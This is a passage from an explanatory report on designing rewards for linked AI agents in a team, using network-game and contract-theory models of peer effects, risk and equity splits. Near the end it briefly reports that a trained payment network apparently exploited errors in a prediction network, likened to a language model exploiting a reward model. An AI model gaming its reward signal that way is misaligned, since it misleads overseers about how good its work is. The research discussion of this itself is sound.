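The cashiers are closer to the average case. Herbst and Mas (2015), in *Peer effects on worker output in the laboratory generalize to the field*, combined 34 studies and found that a worker's productivity rose by an average of 0.12 units for each one-unit rise in a co-worker's. The true effect varied widely between settings, with a standard deviation of 0.16, so negative effects are not rare. If λ were 0.12 in the software project, the coder would supply 1.28 units of effort, compared with 1.24 if only direct links were counted.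 If links between agents were as strong as those typical among people, a developer would therefore lose little by ignoring indirect paths. Those paths become important when links are much stronger or each agent has many of them.

### Linear responses, simultaneous choices and fixed links

In the model, an agent responds by the same amount to each extra unit of a neighbour's effort. Mas and Moretti found some support for this, since a cashier's effect on colleagues rose roughly in a straight line with that cashier's usual speed. But cashiers who were slower than average responded about five times as strongly as faster ones. Larger entries in the slower workers' rows of the table can represent that difference. Another finding is harder to fit: the arrival of a fast cashier raised colleagues' speed by twice as much as a departure lowered it, whereas in a linear model the two effects would be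 the same size.

Ballester and colleagues note that their formula still gives an approximation near the equilibrium when responses are not linear. It should therefore predict the effect of a slightly higher reward more accurately than the effect of removing an agent. Hard limits on effort are another problem for the formula. If a token budget caps every agent's effort in the software project at 1.5, the coder is already at its limit. A higher reward for the designer then has no effect on the tester, because the coder can't increase its effort in response.

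Agents in the model also choose their efforts at the same time, whereas a designer usually finishes before a coder begins. If the designer instead commits to an effort first and expects the other two to respond, it has an extra reason to work harder, because doing so leads the coder to work harder too. With λ at 0.3, the designer's effort rises from 1.59 to 1.78, while the coder's rises only from 1.95 to 2.02. For moderate links like these, the coder remains the most active agent whether or not the designer moves first.

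Timing matters more when efforts are strong substitutes. If λ is −1 among the bug hunters, there are two equilibria, one where only the middle agent works and one where only the outer two do. Who starts first can determine which one they reach. If all three start at an effort of 1 and keep adjusting at the same moment, they reach neither, because they all stop, see that nobody is working, all start again, and repeat the cycle.

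History can also matter among people. Cohen-Cole and Mas (2009), in *Social Norms and Productivity*, found that cashiers in a large grocery chain responded to norms from earlier periods as well as to their current colleagues. A model that counts only present efforts omits the effect of those earlier norms.

Finally, the model takes the network as given. In the supermarket, colleagues who had rarely shared a shift with a cashier had no detectable effect on that cashier's speed, which suggests that links form over time. Agents may also choose whether to take part. Ballester and colleagues suggest adding an earlier stage in which each player decides whether to stay in the network or take an outside option.

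That stage could matter a great deal if three outside firms ran the agents in the software project. In equilibrium an agent's payoff is half the square of its effort, so with λ at 0.3 the designer and the tester each get 1.26 and the coder gets 1.90. An agent working alone gets 0.5. If each firm could earn 1 elsewhere, each would stay as long as it expected the others to stay. But if the coder's firm left, the other two would each get only 0.5 and would leave as well, even though the developer was still offering them the same rewards.

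## How should rewards be spread when stronger rewards expose agents to more risk?

So far the developer has paid every agent at the same rate, and the links alone have determined who works hardest. If the developer can set a different rate for each agent, it could pay more to those whose effort spreads furthest. But results are noisy, so a higher rate also exposes an agent to more risk, for which the developer has to compensate it. Claveria Mayol worked out how to balance the extra effort against this compensation, as did Claveria-Mayol and colleagues.

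### The best reward rates

Both papers keep the network game from the previous section, in which linked agents lower one another's cost of effort. Agent i now receives a fixed payment plus a reward at rate αᵢ per unit of a measured result. In Claveria Mayol's version, the result is the agent's own effort plus random noise, while in the later version it is the whole team's effort plus noise. The best reward rates are the same in both, and only the fixed payments differ.

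The noise has variance σ², and r measures how strongly agents dislike risk. An agent values its reward at the average minus ½rσ²αᵢ². The rate αᵢ is squared because doubling it doubles every swing in the agent's income, which quadruples the variance. If rσ² is 1, risk lowers that value by 0.125 at a rate of 0.5, and by 0.5 at a rate of 1.

The developer sets each fixed payment just high enough to stop the agent from leaving. If agents could earn nothing elsewhere, the developer ends up paying exactly their cost of effort, as reduced by colleagues' help, plus their cost of risk. The fixed payment doesn't affect how hard anyone works, since an agent gets it regardless of the result.

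To find the best rates, split each agent's effort into the αᵢ it would supply alone and the extra sᵢ that it supplies because of its colleagues' help, λ(gᵢ₁e₁ + gᵢ₂e₂ + …). Its cost of effort after help is ½eᵢ² − sᵢeᵢ. Since eᵢ = αᵢ + sᵢ, this simplifies to ½αᵢ² − ½sᵢ². The developer's expected gain is therefore

total effort + ½(s₁² + s₂² + …) − ½(1 + rσ²)(α₁² + α₂² + …)

The previous section's formula gives the efforts as e = Cα, where C = (I − λG)⁻¹, so the extra effort is s = λGCα. At the best rates, a small change in any one of them leaves the gain unchanged, which requires

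(1 + rσ²)α = C′1 + λ²(GC)′GCα

Here 1 is a column of ones and the prime swaps a table's rows and columns. Solving for α gives the rule in both papers:

α* = WC′1, with W = [(1 + rσ²)I − λ²(GC)′GC]⁻¹

C′1 measures each agent's outward influence, or how much the whole team's effort rises when that agent's rate rises by one unit. It is Bonacich centrality calculated over paths leading away from the agent. W adjusts for costs, and a higher rσ² shrinks all its entries because each unit of reward then carries more risk. The term λ²(GC)′GC measures how much two agents influence the same colleagues. Without links, the rule sets every agent's rate at 1/(1 + rσ²).

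The rule works only if links are not too strong, and the limit is stricter than the one needed for the agents' efforts to settle down. In the two-way line of designer, coder and tester, efforts settle down as long as λ is below 0.707. With rσ² at 1, however, the developer has a best scheme only if λ is below about 0.414. Above that, raising the reward rates always adds more than it costs.

Both papers also assume that the reward rises linearly with the result. Claveria Mayol notes that linear rewards aren't generally the best when agents choose their effort only once. The rule therefore gives the best linear scheme, but a nonlinear one may be better.

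### An example with one influential agent

In the one-way line from the previous section, agent 2 affects agents 1 and 3, but they affect nobody. With λ at 0.3, agent 2 has an influence of 1.6, and agents 1 and 3 each have an influence of 1. We assume rσ² is 1.

The extra effort is 0.3α₂ for agents 1 and 3, and zero for agent 2. The developer's gain is then

α₁ + α₃ + 1.6α₂ + 0.09α₂² − α₁² − α₂² − α₃²

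The best rate for agents 1 and 3 is 0.5, the same as without links. Agent 2's best rate is 1.6 ÷ 1.82, or 0.88. Most of the increase comes from agent 2's influence, which alone would raise the rate to 1.6 ÷ 2, or 0.80. The rest comes from the 0.09α₂² term, which is the saving in the other two agents' costs.

| | Reward rate | Effort | Expected total pay | Fixed part of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
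| Agent 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| Agents 1 and 3, each | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| Any agent without links | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Total effort is 2.41 and total pay is 1.20, which leaves the developer a gain of 1.20. Without links, effort would be 1.5 and the gain 0.75. In this model, the developer always keeps half of the expected output under the best scheme.

These figures are for rewards based on each agent's own result. Agents 1 and 3 have negative fixed pay, so each pays the developer 0.17 to take part. They accept because agent 2's help makes their work easier.

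### Common influence

Claveria-Mayol and colleagues explain that when the links are reversed, so that agents 1 and 3 both affect agent 2, a reward for either agent 1 or agent 3 changes the cost of rewarding the other in two opposing ways.

If agent 3's rate rises by one unit, agent 2 works 0.3 units harder. Each further unit of agent 2's effort costs more than the last, so raising agent 1's rate, which also makes agent 2 work harder, now costs more. In the example, this adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to the cost of raising agent 1's rate by one unit. Two agents who affect the same colleague are therefore substitutes as targets for reward.

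On the other hand, help is worth more to an agent that is working harder. Agent 1's extra effort saves agent 2 an additional 0.09, and agent 3's extra effort saves another 0.09 on the work that agent 1 brings about. Two agents are complements as targets when one affects an agent linked to an agent the other affects. Agents 1 and 3 meet this condition too, because each directly raises its own effort and is linked to agent 2.

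The costs and savings sum to 0.09 − 0.18 = −0.09, so on balance each reward makes the other cheaper. The best rate for agent 1 is 0.71, compared with 0.68 if agent 3 had no effect on agent 2. The net effect always goes in this direction when spillovers are positive, because the remaining term, λ²(GC)′GC, has no negative entries. When two agents influence the same colleague, that is therefore a reason to raise both their rewards.

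The effect can also pass along a chain. Both papers use a five-agent network in which agents 1 and 3 affect agent 2, and agents 3 and 5 affect agent 4. When λ is 0.3 and rσ² is 1, the best rates for agents 1 to 5 are 0.73, 0.50, 0.95, 0.50 and 0.73.

If agent 1's link to agent 2 doubles in strength, agent 1's rate rises to 1.09, agent 3's rises to 1.02 and no agent's rate falls. Agent 3's rate rises because agent 2 now works harder and so benefits more from agent 3's help. As agent 3 works harder, so does agent 4, which makes agent 5's help more valuable and raises agent 5's rate slightly, from 0.725 to 0.729. Agents 2 and 4 affect no other agents, and their rates stay at 0.50.

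Claveria-Mayol and colleagues prove that, with positive spillovers, strengthening a link never lowers any agent's reward rate in any network. Claveria Mayol shows that strengthening a link never lowers any agent's effort either. Within this model, a developer who finds that one agent relies on another more than expected therefore has no reason to cut a third agent's reward.

### When the most influential agent doesn't get the strongest reward

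The rule starts from outward influence, but Claveria-Mayol and colleagues show that the most influential agent is guaranteed the highest rate only when risk is large. In their example, seven agents form a line and each affects the next, much as the supermarket cashiers responded to colleagues standing behind them. Agent 1 has the most influence because its effort reaches everyone, and agent 7 has the least.

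The table applies their rule with λ = 0.5. It gives each agent's best rate as a multiple of what an agent without links would get at the same risk.

| rσ² | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Agent 6 | Agent 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00 | 8.50 | 9.00 | 8.50 | 7.00 | 4.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.99 | 3.23 | 3.27 | 3.14 | 2.78 | 2.13 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 1.97 | 1.91 | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.00 |
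| No limit | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.94 | 1.88 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

The bottom row is each agent's influence. But when risk is small, agent 3 gets the highest rate and agent 1 only ties with agent 5.

The case with no risk is the easiest to understand, because the rule then reduces to

αᵢ = 1 + λ(g₁ᵢe₁ + g₂ᵢe₂ + …)

Each agent's reward rate is 1 for its own output, plus the value of the help it gives directly to others. That help is worth more when the agent receiving it works harder. Agent 3 helps agent 4, which is in the middle of the line and works hardest, supplying 16 units of effort, so agent 3's rate is 1 + 0.5 × 16 = 9. Agent 1 helps agent 2, which supplies only 12 units, so agent 1's rate is 7. The formula leaves out indirect influence because agent 2's rate already rewards it for helping agent 3, and the developer need not reward agent 1 for that help too.

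When risk is a serious concern, rewarding every agent for all the help it gives would expose the agents to too much of it. The developer gets more benefit from the same amount of risk by focusing rewards on the agents whose effort spreads furthest, which favours agent 1.

Claveria-Mayol and colleagues prove that every network has a level of risk above which agents' rates rank in exactly the same order as their influence. They don't say how high that level is, but in this line agent 1 gets the top rate only when rσ² exceeds about 18. At that level of risk, an agent without links would get a rate of only about 0.05. A developer who ranked agents by influence would therefore get the order wrong at most levels of risk where strong rewards are worth offering, although the error at the top of the line would be small once risk was considerable.

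Differences in agents' effort costs can matter as much as their positions. Claveria Mayol considers three agents in a line with two-way links, where effort costs the middle agent twice as much as the others. When links are weak, the outer agents get higher reward rates than the middle agent. Once link strength passes about 0.12, the middle agent gets the highest rate. If the developer can choose the agents' positions, it does better to put a low-cost agent in the middle, however strong the links are.

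An influential agent can also warrant a stronger reward when nobody minds risk, if the links work differently. *Contracting a Crowd of Heterogeneous Agents* (Alonso Alvarez, Bayraktar and Ekren, 2025) studies risk-neutral agents on a project that runs over time. One agent's output directly raises the growth of another's, instead of making the other's effort easier. If agent 2 affects two others at a strength of 0.3 each over one unit of time, its rate starts at 1.6 and falls steadily to 1, because its influence has less and less time left to act. In the line of seven, agent 1 would have the highest rate until the end.

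The two models give different results for agent 1 because help in Alonso Alvarez and colleagues' model adds the same amount however hard the recipient works. A finding that every other agent can use might help in this way. A clear design fits the cost model better because it saves more work for a coder that has more to write. The developer needs to know which kind of link its agents have before deciding whether to reward influence or direct help.

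### Negative spillovers

When agents get in one another's way, the same rule favours the agents who do the least harm. If λ is −0.3 in the example where agent 2 affects the other two, each unit of agent 2's effort reduces their combined effort by 0.6, so agent 2's influence is 0.4. Its best rate falls from 0.88 to 0.22, while the other agents' rates stay at 0.50. The developer gains 0.54, compared with 0.75 without links.

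The best split of rewards is more extreme for the three bug hunters, where the middle agent's part of the program overlaps with both of the others' parts. When λ is −0.3 and rσ² is 1, the developer does best to leave the middle agent idle and reward the outer two at a rate of 0.50. The coder held the same middle position in the software project, but there it was the agent most worth rewarding.

Claveria-Mayol and colleagues contrast this model with ones in which raising or lowering an agent's incentives is costly. In those models, the best plan alternates along the network, raising one agent's incentives and lowering its neighbour's. In this model, a lower rate saves money by reducing risk, so the developer has no reason to follow that pattern.

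### Production in modules

So far we have assumed that one agent's output can replace another's. That often isn't true of software, where excellent code doesn't make up for a lack of testing. Claveria-Mayol and colleagues therefore also consider production in modules, where efforts add up within a team but the final result is only as good as the weakest team's total.

The rule becomes α* = WC′μ, where μ replaces the vector of ones that counted everyone's effort equally. The vector μ gives each team a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A team has a larger weight if it is harder for that team to keep up with the others. When there are no links between agents, the weights depend only on team size, and reward rates are inversely proportional to team size.

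Suppose 100 agents write code and a single agent must approve all of it. If rσ² is 1, the reviewer's rate is 0.495 and each coder's is 0.005. The reviewer's rate is higher because it has to match the effort of 100 others by itself, not because it is more skilled or influential.

Links within one team can also raise rewards in another. Claveria-Mayol and colleagues simulate a team of four and a team of six with similar links inside each. When they add links only within the smaller team, its members' reward rates rise by 17%. Rates in the larger team rise by 52%, from 0.31 to 0.47, even though it gains no links. The smaller team can now produce more at a given cost, but this is useful only if the larger team also produces more.

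At the extreme, each agent is a team of one and all of them are essential. Rates are then proportional to 1 − λdᵢ, where dᵢ is the total strength of the links through which others affect agent i. Influence on others no longer counts. In the two-way line of designer, coder and tester, with λ at 0.3 and rσ² at 1, this reverses the ranking:

| | Designer and tester, each | Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Efforts add up | 1.07 | 1.36 |
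| Every agent is essential | 0.40 | 0.23 |

The coder gets help from both sides, which makes its work easier, so a small reward is enough to keep it from slacking. A larger reward for the coder wouldn't lead the others to do more, because no agent gains by doing better than the weakest part. A developer who knew the network perfectly but misjudged how the pieces combine would give the coder the largest reward, even though it needs the smallest.

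The essential-agent result depends on the agents expecting one another to work. If each agent expects the others to do nothing, its best choice is also to do nothing, whatever the rates. Claveria-Mayol and colleagues assume that agents settle on the highest effort they can sustain.

### What depends on risk aversion and fixed payments

In the example where agent 2 affects the other two, the agents' dislike of risk reduces the developer's possible gain by more than half. If rσ² were zero instead of 1, the best rate would be 1.95 for agent 2 and 1 for the others. The developer would then gain 2.56 instead of 1.20, which is as much as it would gain if it could observe effort and pay for it directly.

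The rule without risk suits a developer that trains its own agents, since standard training ignores variation in scores. It is also simpler to use because the developer only has to estimate how much each agent helps those it affects directly.

In the model, agents 1 and 3 are better off when agent 2 works harder, and the developer collects that benefit by lowering their fixed pay. This is part of why it rewards agent 2 so strongly. If the developer can't charge anyone a fee, with λ still at 0.3 and rσ² still at 1, the best rates are 0.68 for agent 2 and 0.40 for the others, who each keep a surplus of about 0.10. The developer's gain falls from 1.20 to 0.94, so it loses more than half of the 0.45 that the links had added.

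The fees are much larger if the developer can measure only the team's result. Agent 2 would have to pay 1.34 to take part and the others 0.99 each, against an expected team output of 2.41. Few firms would pay that much to work on a project. The three rates add up to 1.88, so the developer would also lose 0.88 on every unit of output above what it expected.

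## How should a single team reward be divided among linked agents?

In Dasaratha and colleagues' model, the developer promises each agent a payment that depends only on the project's outcome and cannot be negative, so it cannot charge agents a fee to take part. If the project can only succeed or fail, paying for failure just weakens incentives, so the developer only has to decide how much to pay each agent on success. How to divide the reward matters mainly when the developer hires outside firms, since training scores don't have to be divided.

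In this section, linked agents make one another's effort more productive, as in the earlier formula for team performance, whereas in the previous section they lowered one another's cost of effort.

### The balance condition

Suppose agent i receives τᵢ if the project succeeds, and values that payment at uᵢ. Its effort aᵢ costs it ½aᵢ². One more unit of its effort raises performance by αᵢ, which is the agent's productivity, and one more unit of performance raises the chance of success by p. The agent works until the last unit of effort costs as much as it brings in:

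aᵢ = p × uᵢ × αᵢ

We can now follow a small increase in agent i's payment through the team.

1. The agent values each extra unit of money at mᵢ, its marginal utility of money, so its effort rises by pαᵢmᵢ per unit.
2. Each unit of that effort raises a linked agent j's productivity by gⱼᵢ, so agent j adds puⱼgⱼᵢ units of its own. Agent j's neighbours respond to that, and so on.
3. The total effect on performance of one initial unit of agent i's effort is the agent's centrality, cᵢ. It consists of the direct effect plus everything that passes through the others:

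cᵢ = αᵢ + pu₁g₁ᵢc₁ + pu₂g₂ᵢc₂ + …

An extra unit of money for agent i therefore raises performance in proportion to αᵢcᵢmᵢ. Because the developer pays only on success, the promise costs it the same whoever receives it. If the product were larger for the coder than for the tester, the developer could move a little money from the tester to the coder and get better performance for the same outlay. Under the best scheme, this product must therefore be the same for every agent who receives anything:

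productivity × centrality × marginal utility of money = constant

Dasaratha and colleagues call this the balance condition. They show that if p changes as performance improves, every agent's effect is rescaled by the same factor, so the comparison stays the same. If some agents' effort costs rise more steeply than others', the third term must also account for that, because those agents respond less to money.

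Suppose that in the line of designer, coder and tester, each link is 0.5, each agent has a standalone productivity of 1, p is 0.5, and agents value money at face value. If the developer promises each agent 20% of the program's value, the terms are as follows.

| | Productivity | Centrality | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer and tester, each | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| Coder | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.35 |

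An extra unit of money raises performance 14% more if it goes to the coder. The products become equal when the coder gets 30% and the other two get 15% each. In this example the developer gains little from the change, since the chance of acceptance rises only from 16.7% to 16.9%.

The same reasoning shows which outcomes to pay for when there are more than two. Suppose one more unit of performance raises the chance of a merely satisfied customer from 40% to 42%, and that of a delighted one from 5% to 6%. Promising to pay 1 for a satisfied customer costs the developer 0.40 on average and gives the agent 0.02 of incentive. Promising the same for a delighted customer costs 0.05 and gives 0.01, which is four times as much incentive per unit spent. The developer should therefore pay agents who don't mind risk only for delighted customers. For agents who dislike risk, the developer may do better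 to spread payments over several outcomes.

### Why centrality depends on the payments

In the network games of the earlier sections, each agent's response had a fixed strength, λ times a link. Here the strength is puⱼgⱼᵢ, which depends on agent j's own payment. When the coder's share is 20%, one more unit of the designer's effort leads the coder to add 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05 units. Doubling the coder's share doubles this response. If the coder gets nothing, it doesn't respond, and the designer's effort no longer affects the tester.

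Payments change the agents' centralities, so the developer has to find payments that satisfy the balance condition given the centralities those payments produce. It can't measure every agent's centrality first and then set payments to match.

### From individual productivity to complementarity

When agents differ in how much they achieve alone and how much they help others, the best division of the reward depends on the strength of the spillovers between them. Dasaratha and colleagues illustrate this with a team of two specialists and two collaborators. Each specialist has a standalone productivity of 0.3 and a complementarity of 0.15, while each collaborator has a standalone productivity of 0.15 and a complementarity of 0.3. The link between any two agents equals the product of their complementarities, multiplied by a number that sets the overall strength of spillovers. Each agent values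 a payment at the square root of the amount.

When spillovers are close to zero, each specialist should get about sixteen times as much as each collaborator. Without spillovers, an agent's centrality equals its productivity, so the product of the two is four times as large for a specialist as for a collaborator. To offset this, the specialist's marginal utility of money must be a quarter of the collaborator's, which requires sixteen times the payment under square-root utility.

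As spillovers grow, most of the effect of a payment comes through other agents, and complementarity replaces productivity in this calculation. The table shows the solutions to the team's balance condition at different spillover strengths, measured by the largest eigenvalue of the table of responses. This eigenvalue must stay below 1 for the same reason as the largest eigenvalue of λG.

| Strength of spillovers | Specialist's pay : collaborator's pay |
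|---|---|
| Near 0 | 16 : 1 |
| 0.1 | 6.5 : 1 |
| 0.43 | 1 : 1 |
| 0.7 | 1 : 3.7 |
| 0.9 | 1 : 9.8 |
| Near 1 | 1 : 16 |

The 16 : 1 ratio depends on the assumption of square-root utility. If marginal utility were inversely proportional to the payment, the most extreme payment ratios would be 4 : 1 and 1 : 4. The reversal would still occur, so a developer who tests agents one at a time and pays them by their scores could give the smallest payments to the agents that should get the largest.

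### Equally productive agents

To isolate the effect of the network, Dasaratha and colleagues give all agents the same standalone productivity and assume that they value money at face value. The best payments then satisfy a simple rule called balanced neighbourhood equity. For each rewarded agent, add up its neighbours' payments, weighted by the strength of the links. The total, b, must be the same for everyone:

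gᵢ₁τ₁ + gᵢ₂τ₂ + … = b

We can check that such payments meet the balance condition. Suppose each agent's effort is proportional to its payment. Every agent's neighbours then supply the same weighted total of effort, so every agent has the same productivity, α. Each agent's effort is therefore pατᵢ, which is proportional to its payment, as we supposed. If all agents also have the same centrality, c, the centrality formula becomes c = α + pbc for each of them. This gives c = α ÷ (1 − pb), so the products are equal. Dasaratha and colleagues prove that the best payments must take this form.

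In matrix terms, the rule is Gτ = b**1**, where **1** is a column of ones and G covers only the rewarded agents. If G has an inverse, the payments are proportional to G⁻¹**1**. Doubling the strength of every link leaves the proportions unchanged. Stronger spillovers did change who got the most in the team of four, because those agents differed in productivity.

The rule can lower an agent's share when one of its own links gets stronger. Take three agents with a link of 1 between agents 1 and 2, a link of 0.8 between agents 1 and 3, and a link of g between agents 2 and 3. The three balance equations are

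τ₂ + 0.8τ₃ = b  
τ₁ + gτ₃ = b  
0.8τ₁ + gτ₂ = b

Solving them gives each agent's share of the total paid to the team.

| g | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.3 | 47.4% | 42.1% | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 43.0% | 37.1% | 19.9% |
| 0.6 | 40.9% | 36.4% | 22.7% |
| 0.7 | 38.7% | 36.2% | 25.1% |
| 0.8 | 36.4% | 36.4% | 27.3% |

When g rises from 0.5 to 0.6, agent 2's share falls from 37.1% to 36.4%, even though one of agent 2's links is stronger and no link is weaker. The stronger link makes it more worthwhile to reward agent 3, whose share rises by 2.9 percentage points. Agents 2 and 3 are both neighbours of agent 1, so this adds 0.8 × 2.9 = 2.3 points to the total around agent 1. But the common total b rises by only 1.6 points, from 53.0 to 54.5, so agent 2's share has to fall by the difference, about 0.7 points, as agent 3 takes over part of agent 2's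 role in motivating agent 1.

Agent 2's share shrinks enough that its payment falls even though the total payment rises. If p is 0.5, the developer's best total payment rises only from 55.9% to 56.1% of the project's value, while agent 2's payment falls from 20.7% to 20.4%. As g rises from 0.2 to 0.5, agent 2's expected gain, net of effort, falls by about 16%, although the chance of success rises. Dasaratha and colleagues point out that agents may therefore refuse to form links that would help the team, even if the links cost nothing.

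In the model of Claveria-Mayol and colleagues, a stronger link never lowers anyone's reward. The main reason for the difference from the model with a single team reward is that part of the cost of rewarding each agent grows with the square of that agent's own rate. A stronger link can make it worth paying some agents more, but the developer saves nothing by moving money away from the others. With a single team reward, each unit promised costs the same whoever gets it, so the developer moves money to wherever it achieves most. Fees also matter, because without them the agents keep what they gain from better links and the developer has less reason to raise everyone's reward.

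A developer should expect a new link to leave some agents worse off if the agents take equity in a joint product, but not if the developer has separate contracts with risk-averse firms and can adjust their fixed pay.

### Which agents get nothing

Agent 3 gets nothing when the link strength g is 0.2 or less. Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2023) study which agents to reward in *Equity Pay in Networked Teams*, and show that, for a given total payment, the developer should choose the team and division that maximise b. This is equivalent to maximising the sum, over all linked pairs, of the product of the link's strength and the two agents' shares.

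With three agents, the developer should reward all of them only if the combined strength of the two weaker links is greater than the strength of the strongest link. Otherwise, it should split the reward equally between the two agents joined by the strongest link. The third agent then does no work, because it has no reason to work without a reward.

In the software project, the sum is proportional to the coder's share times the combined share of the other two. It is largest when the coder gets half of the team's total share, however the designer and tester divide the rest. The developer could give the coder and the designer 30% of the program's value each and the tester nothing, and the chance of acceptance would still be 16.9%. If the coder's link with the tester were even slightly weaker than its link with the designer, giving the tester nothing would be strictly better than giving it a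 share.

For larger teams, Dasaratha and colleagues prove that any two rewarded agents must either have a direct link or share a rewarded neighbour. Giving a share to one agent leaves less for the others. The extra effort that agents draw from each other makes up for this within a close-knit group, but not between distant groups. If all links are equally strong, the developer can always do as well as possible by splitting the money equally among the largest group in which every agent is linked to every other.

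Rewarding only a small, closely linked team can raise the total cost of the agents' effort. In one example, ten agents stand in a circle, and each has a link to everyone except the agent directly opposite. The developer gets the same chance of success by rewarding all ten or any five who are all linked to one another. But each of the five has to work twice as hard, and because each agent's cost rises with the square of its effort, the total cost doubles. If the links among the five were slightly stronger, the developer would prefer the small team. A developer that paid for the agents' computing itself would have a reason to prefer the larger one.

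Dropping the tester does no harm here only because the model again lets one agent's standalone work replace another's. The 2023 paper also notes that differences in standalone productivity complicate the choice, since a weakly linked agent may be worth rewarding for what it achieves alone. The network results hold again only as complementarities become very large. With a separate measure of the tester's work, the developer might be able to motivate the tester without reducing the other two agents' shares.

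### When the whole team's efforts are complements

Dasaratha and colleagues also solve a case in which agents' efforts are complementary across the whole team rather than between separate pairs. Each agent has a weight, γᵢ, for how much its effort matters. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how easily one agent's effort can replace another's. If agents are risk-neutral, the best payment to each is proportional to γᵢ raised to the power ε.

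Suppose the coder's weight is twice the tester's. The coder should then get four times as much as the tester if ε is 2, twice as much if ε is 1, and about 1.4 times as much if ε is ½. As ε approaches zero, performance depends only on whichever agent does least, and the two should get the same. If their efforts are perfect substitutes, the whole reward should go to the coder.

The better the agents can stand in for one another, the more unequal their rewards should be. When ε is 1 or less, a software team can't be left without a tester, as it can in the pairwise model, because performance falls to zero if any agent stops working. The equal split at ε = 0 differs from the previous section's result for essential agents, where the coder needed the smallest reward because colleagues made the coder's work easier. Here, effort is equally hard for all agents.

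### Unequal rewards for identical agents

Winter showed in 2004 that agents with the same abilities and links may still warrant different rewards when their efforts are complements and the developer wants to be sure that everyone works. Suppose two agents can each work at a cost of 10, and the chance of success is 10% if neither works, 40% if one does and 90% if both do. A promise of 20 for success is just enough for an agent that expects its colleague to work, since its own work adds 50% of 20. If it expects its colleague to idle, its work adds only 30% of 20, so promising 20 to each could leave both idle. The developer can instead promise one agent just over 33, which makes it work whatever the other does. The other agent will then work for 20 because it can expect its colleague to work.

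This reasoning doesn't apply when agents' efforts are substitutes, because an agent then wants to do less when a colleague works hard. Economists had therefore mostly concluded that identical agents in this situation should receive equal pay. Yildirim (2023), in *Free-riding and Unequal Pay in Symmetric Teams*, found an exception in projects where agents can delay.

His agents work towards a single breakthrough, such as a new drug. Each chooses a rate of effort x, and the chance of a breakthrough at any moment depends on the total rate, X. Effort costs h(x) per unit of time, and h′(x) is the cost of its last unit. Agents discount future rewards at rate r, so a low r means that they are patient. To get an agent to work at rate x, the principal must promise it

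v(x) = h′(x) + [h′(x)X − h(x)] ÷ r

The first term compensates the agent for its effort, and the rest compensates it for not waiting in the hope that another agent will make the breakthrough.

Suppose a principal wants a total rate of 3 from two agents, with r = 1 and h(x) = x²·³ ÷ 2.3. If both agents work at a rate of 1.5, each needs a promise of 5.67, or 11.34 in total. If one works at a rate of 2.73 and the other at 0.28, the promises are 10.36 and 0.72, or 11.09 in total, which saves the principal about 2%.

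The saving arises because an agent that already does most of the work gains little by waiting for others to do it. Beyond a certain point, the principal can therefore get each additional unit of effort from that agent with a smaller increase in its promised reward. If two agents were past that point, the principal could always save money by getting slightly more effort from one and slightly less from the other. Yildirim proves that, when promised rewards follow this pattern, the best scheme either pays everyone equally or pays one "leader" more and all the others the same lower amount.

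A leader is more likely to be worthwhile when agents are patient, the team is small, the principal needs a faster breakthrough, or effort spills over between agents. In the example, unequal pay is certain to be better once the target rate exceeds 1.5. If each agent's effort also contributes half as much again through its colleague, that threshold falls to 1.

The result depends heavily on how fast effort costs rise. When costs are proportional to a power of effort, as in the example, Yildirim's condition guarantees that unequal pay is best only if the power is between 2 and 2 + 1/n for a team of n agents, or between 2 and 2.1 for ten agents. If costs rise with the cube of effort or faster, equal pay is always best. A developer therefore needs good evidence about the costs of identical agents before paying them unequally.

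### Computing the payments when there is no formula

Dasaratha and colleagues know of no explicit solution for arbitrary networks in which agents also differ in productivity, but the developer can still use the balance condition to search for a scheme. The developer can start with any payments, predict each agent's effort, calculate each agent's three-part product and move some money towards the agents with the highest products, repeating these steps until the products are equal. Several different teams can satisfy the condition, so the result may not be the best scheme, and the developer should try more than one starting point. The developer also needs a reasonably accurate table of links, since small errors can send money to the wrong agents when spillovers are strong.

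If agents choose among separate actions instead of adjusting their effort smoothly, the developer needs another method. In *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026) trained a neural network to propose payments for two agents. Its inputs are the cost of each combination of actions, the probability that each combination leads to each outcome, and the value of each outcome to the principal. A second, pretrained network predicts how the agents will respond. Because this prediction changes smoothly with the payments, the training algorithm can work backwards from the principal's expected profit to find which payments to adjust.

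The predicted responses are correlated equilibria, in which a coordinator recommends an action to each agent and no agent gains by ignoring the advice. Thoma and colleagues also used a looser version, in which agents must decide whether to follow the advice before they hear it. They tested the method on random problems with 2 to 16 actions per agent and 2 to 10 outcomes, each worth between −5 and 5 to the principal.

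By the prediction network's estimates, the proposed payments raised the principal's profit by an average of 0.25, or 0.33 under the looser version. When an exact solver worked out the agents' responses, the average gains were only 0.05 and 0.20, and 48% of the proposed schemes (25% under the looser version) left the principal worse off than paying nothing. Thoma and colleagues suggest that the payment network may have exploited errors in the prediction network, much as a language model can exploit errors in a reward model.

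The proposals were more useful as starting points for a local search. Trying up to 400 adjustments to each one raised the average gains under the exact solver to 0.29 and 0.52, and cut the share of harmful schemes to 7% and 3%. The method is hard to extend to larger teams because computation grows with the number of combinations of actions. Two agents with 16 actions each have 256 combinations, while six such agents have almost 17 million.

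## How much is a reward scheme worth as links are added?

Links between agents can raise the value of a reward scheme in two ways. If each agent's effort makes its colleagues' work easier, the same rewards produce more effort, even if the developer knows nothing about the network. The developer can then gain more by redesigning the rewards to suit the links, which requires knowing a good deal about the network.

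### Two gains from the same links

The risk model from the section on spreading rewards gives a simple answer when all agents have equal positions. Suppose each agent affects d others and d others affect it, with strength λ per link, and let x = λd. If everyone has the reward rate α, everyone supplies the same effort, e = α ÷ (1 − x). When the developer sets fixed pay so that agents just cover their costs, its gain per agent is

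e − ½(1 − 2x)e² − ½rσ²α²

The first term is output, the second is the cost of effort after colleagues' help, and the third is the cost of risk. The gain is largest when

α = (1 − x) ÷ [(1 − 2x) + rσ²(1 − x)²]

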